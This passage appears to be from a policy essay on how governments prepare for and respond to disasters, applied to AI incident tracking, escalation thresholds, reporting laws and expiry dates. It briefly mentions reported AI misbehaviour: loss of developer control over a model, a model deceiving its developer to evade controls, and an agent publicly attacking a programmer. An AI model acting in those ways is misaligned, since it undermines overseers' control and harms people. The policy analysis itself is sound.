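New York City had been planning for climate risks for at least five years when Sandy struck in October 2012, killing 44 residents and costing the city $19 billion. McCraine and Surminski (2019), in *Understanding decisions and disasters*, held 16 interviews with people involved in the city's climate policy and studied a decade of its plans. They found that the storm mainly prompted the city to carry out existing plans. Work on new flood maps and on the city's main recovery report had begun before Sandy. A planning consultant told them that most of what the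 city was getting done dated from before the storm, and that "anything new is struggling to get off the ground."

Having plans ready helped the city act quickly and win federal money, but it also narrowed the debate. The plans favoured protecting the waterfront, so officials gave little thought to moving people away from it, and developers kept building there. One interviewee said Mayor Michael Bloomberg's staff could consider only measures they could start before he left office and that needed no state or federal help. Federal grants were for the kind of damage Sandy had done, which drew attention away from heatwaves and sudden downpours. In September 2021, 13 New Yorkers drowned in basement apartments during Hurricane Ida, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet.

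The study had no unprepared city for comparison, and some of the people who credited the plans had helped write them. Ready plans didn't guarantee fast construction. By 2019 New York had spent only 54 percent of the $14.7 billion set aside for rebuilding and protection.

A government can also have the wrong proposals ready. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and spilling about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the Obama administration broke up the agency that leased the seabed, collected oil revenue and regulated drilling. "Reform in Real Time," Carrigan's chapter in *Policy Shock*, explains that earlier reformers had wanted to bring these jobs closer together, mostly to improve revenue collection. The split changed little about how the staff worked.

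Carrigan sees one advantage in such a symbolic reform. In May 2010, Americans polled by Gallup favoured protecting the environment over producing energy by 16 percentage points. By the following March, they favoured energy production by 9 points. Breaking up the agency satisfied the demand for action without committing the country to a policy that most people soon stopped wanting. But this is a weak defence of doing so little, because public concern had faded much faster than the risk of another blowout.

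Drafting an AI bill before a disaster is not enough. The AI Kill Switch Act predated the news of the Hugging Face breach and probably would not have covered it. Its drafters could have found such gaps by going through 20 or 30 past incidents, including some dull ones, and asking what the bill would have changed in each. If a catastrophe might leave nobody able to pass a law, lawmakers have to pass one beforehand.

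### Counting ordinary cases

To test a rule on dull incidents, lawmakers need a record of them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from press reports, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. It can show that a kind of harm has occurred, and often how. It can't show how common the harm is, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

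If reports of AI failures double, people may be using AI twice as much, AI may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may be reporting twice the share of failures. Telling which requires knowing how much people use AI and what share of failures is reported.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the database against a much better record. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how far the cars drive. The monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers used each record to judge how serious the problem was each month, the two judgments agreed 15 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

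Some mismatch was inevitable, because the database never had more than four such incidents in a month and tends to omit minor collisions. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed about level while the cars drove more miles. The rate per mile seemed to fall, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues propose tracking AI incidents as health agencies track an epidemic with incomplete case counts. For each kind of harm, experts would declare which of six stages it had reached:

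1. no known cases
2. rare cases
3. rapid growth without effective controls
4. persistently common, without effective controls
5. persistently common, but with controls that reduce the harm
6. rare, with effective controls

A statistical model would first adjust the counts for late reports, growth in use and media attention. Experts would then add what they knew about the technology, because the model did badly on its own. The response would depend on the stage, ranging from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits.

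Applied to 296 deepfake incidents, the method put the turning point in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. This could give regulators an earlier warning, but the estimate rests on a weak measure of use. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers counted how many users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had starred eight deepfake tools. Their standard rules also classed deepfakes since 2022 as common but controlled. The researchers overrode this because they knew of no countermeasure that had lastingly reduced the harm. They may well be right, but another panel could have chosen differently.

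AI companies could make estimates of how often AI systems cause harm much more reliable by publishing how much people use each system and checking a random sample of that use for harm. Counting would still help least with the worst harms. Even if the true rate were 3 disasters per million tasks, AI agents would have a 5 percent chance of completing a million tasks without one. At a billion tasks a year, that rate would mean 3,000 disasters a year.

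### Thresholds set in advance

Governments can also decide beforehand which incidents require action, so that the response depends less on how much attention they get. International health rules, for example, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues drew on rules like this to write eight criteria for AI incidents. Officials would ask whether AI helped cause the incident, whether it shared a cause with earlier ones, how severe and reversible the harm was, and whether it could spread across borders. Three kinds of event would require escalation even if nobody had been hurt yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over a model. The researchers then tried the criteria on ten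 incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate to international coordination | Chinese state hacking with Claude; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
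| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events such as the hacking operation. A single fake image or troubling conversation was too minor to count, so the researchers had to group such cases together. Even grouped, the images and the psychological harm each scored no higher than 3 out of 5 in any category of harm, below the severity threshold of 4. The decision to escalate them therefore seems to have relied on judgment as well as the written rule.

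Gomez and colleagues conclude that AI laws miss incidents for four reasons. The laws usually wait for confirmed harm, assess each incident separately, rely on some legal tests that developers can't measure, and look for sudden events even though some harm is continuous. For continuous harm, they suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and respond when losses rise above a set level.

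The ten incidents were mostly well known, so the test shows little about how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. Suppose officials receive 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 are serious. If a threshold catches 90 percent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, officials will have to find 90 serious cases among 1,080 alarms. Before adopting a threshold, a regulator should try it on a random sample of ordinary reports.

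For irreversible harm, the threshold has to be an early sign of danger. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but regulators who waited for losses on that scale would act too late. The three automatic triggers are more useful, and the Hugging Face breach would probably have met the one for loss of control. But a threshold helps only once someone notices that a system has crossed it, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

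### Compulsory reports and independent investigators

AI developers are often the first to see a dangerous event and have little reason to publicise it. Several laws therefore require them to report the most serious incidents.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police |
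| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European AI Office |

The EU Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but that duty will have little effect until the postponed rules on those systems apply. New York will also let members of the public report incidents. Its legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

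Most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Gomez and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, no binding AI law required companies to report near misses. Aviation's confidential reports are valuable largely because they cover flights on which nobody was hurt.

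California's reports are also exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may black out what they call trade secrets. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but outsiders can't check whether officials have understood an incident. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary every year. If the summary gives the number of reports but not the amount of use, readers won't be able to calculate a rate, which is also a weakness of the incident database.

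A company's report gives only the company's account of what happened. In 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on aviation accident investigators, to examine serious failures independently. Balleisen and colleagues similarly suggest permanent expert investigators as an alternative to a new commission after each crisis. According to Balleisen's outline, such a body needs independence, legal powers, enough money, and a way to check whether anyone follows its recommendations.

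Two American boards show how such a body can fail. In 2014 a congressional committee accused the chairman of the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, of driving away all its experienced investigators. Bennear (2014) cites this case and argues that independence is necessary but not enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, studied major hacking incidents but could not compel anyone to give evidence. It was also created by executive order, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI board would be less likely to fail if it had its own statute, the power to demand records, and engineers who can interpret them. Developers would also have to keep detailed logs of what their agents do.

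Lawmakers who wait for investigators to finish can have time to address a disaster's causes. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain held a public inquiry that took about two years. The government then moved offshore safety to a regulator with no role in promoting oil production, and made companies show in writing why each installation was safe. The United States, by contrast, broke up its offshore agency before investigators had established why the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

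No board could investigate an AI catastrophe that left no survivors, but one could reduce the danger by studying smaller failures first. To do that, it would need the power to investigate incidents in which nobody died.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Lawmakers who have to act before an investigation is finished can put an end date on the law. Romano wanted this for financial laws passed in a crisis, while Coffee feared that lobbyists would use the date to get rid of good laws. Nobody appears to have counted how many expiring laws get a serious review and how many are simply renewed, but there are well-documented cases of both.

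Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, after hearings, it made 14 of those powers permanent and added some safeguards. The other two, along with a related power from 2004, kept expiry dates. Between December 2009 and May 2011, Congress extended these three powers four times without changing them.

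Throughout that period, the government was secretly using one of the powers to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed this in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. When the powers came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline had forced a vote each time, but members had little public evidence to debate until the leak. In March 2020 the three powers lapsed because Congress could not agree on a new version.

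Some temporary laws have lasted for decades. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, which Parliament passed within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, originally needed renewal every six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than 25 years, and then passed a permanent law. Legislators can also ignore an expiry date if missing it has no consequences. The Congressional Budget Office found that in 2024 Congress provided about $516 billion for activities whose funding authorisation had expired.

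Reviews seem to work better when someone has the job of preparing them. In Texas, most state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep them, and a commission with its own staff examines each one beforehand. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies, merged about 50 more and changed many of those it kept. A legislature could use the same procedure for crisis laws, although the Texas results are for agencies.

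SB 53 has no general expiry date, but California's Department of Technology must start reviewing definitions such as "frontier model" by 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These reviews could keep the law from becoming outdated the way the 1894 lifeboat table did, but updating definitions won't show whether the law prevents harm.

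The European Union revised part of its AI Act before applying it. Many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

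The delay made practical sense because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. But lawmakers still don't know what the duties will cost or how much harm they will prevent. In the debate, they had to rely on forecasts, many of them from companies that wanted lighter rules. Starting with one kind of system, such as recruitment software, would have produced some evidence while the other duties were on hold.

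An expiry date is riskier for a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe. As with the American ship reforms after 1915, a few years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of whether the rule worked, yet legislators might let it lapse because nothing had happened. They could instead require regular reviews based on near misses and safety tests, and keep the rule in force unless they vote to repeal it.
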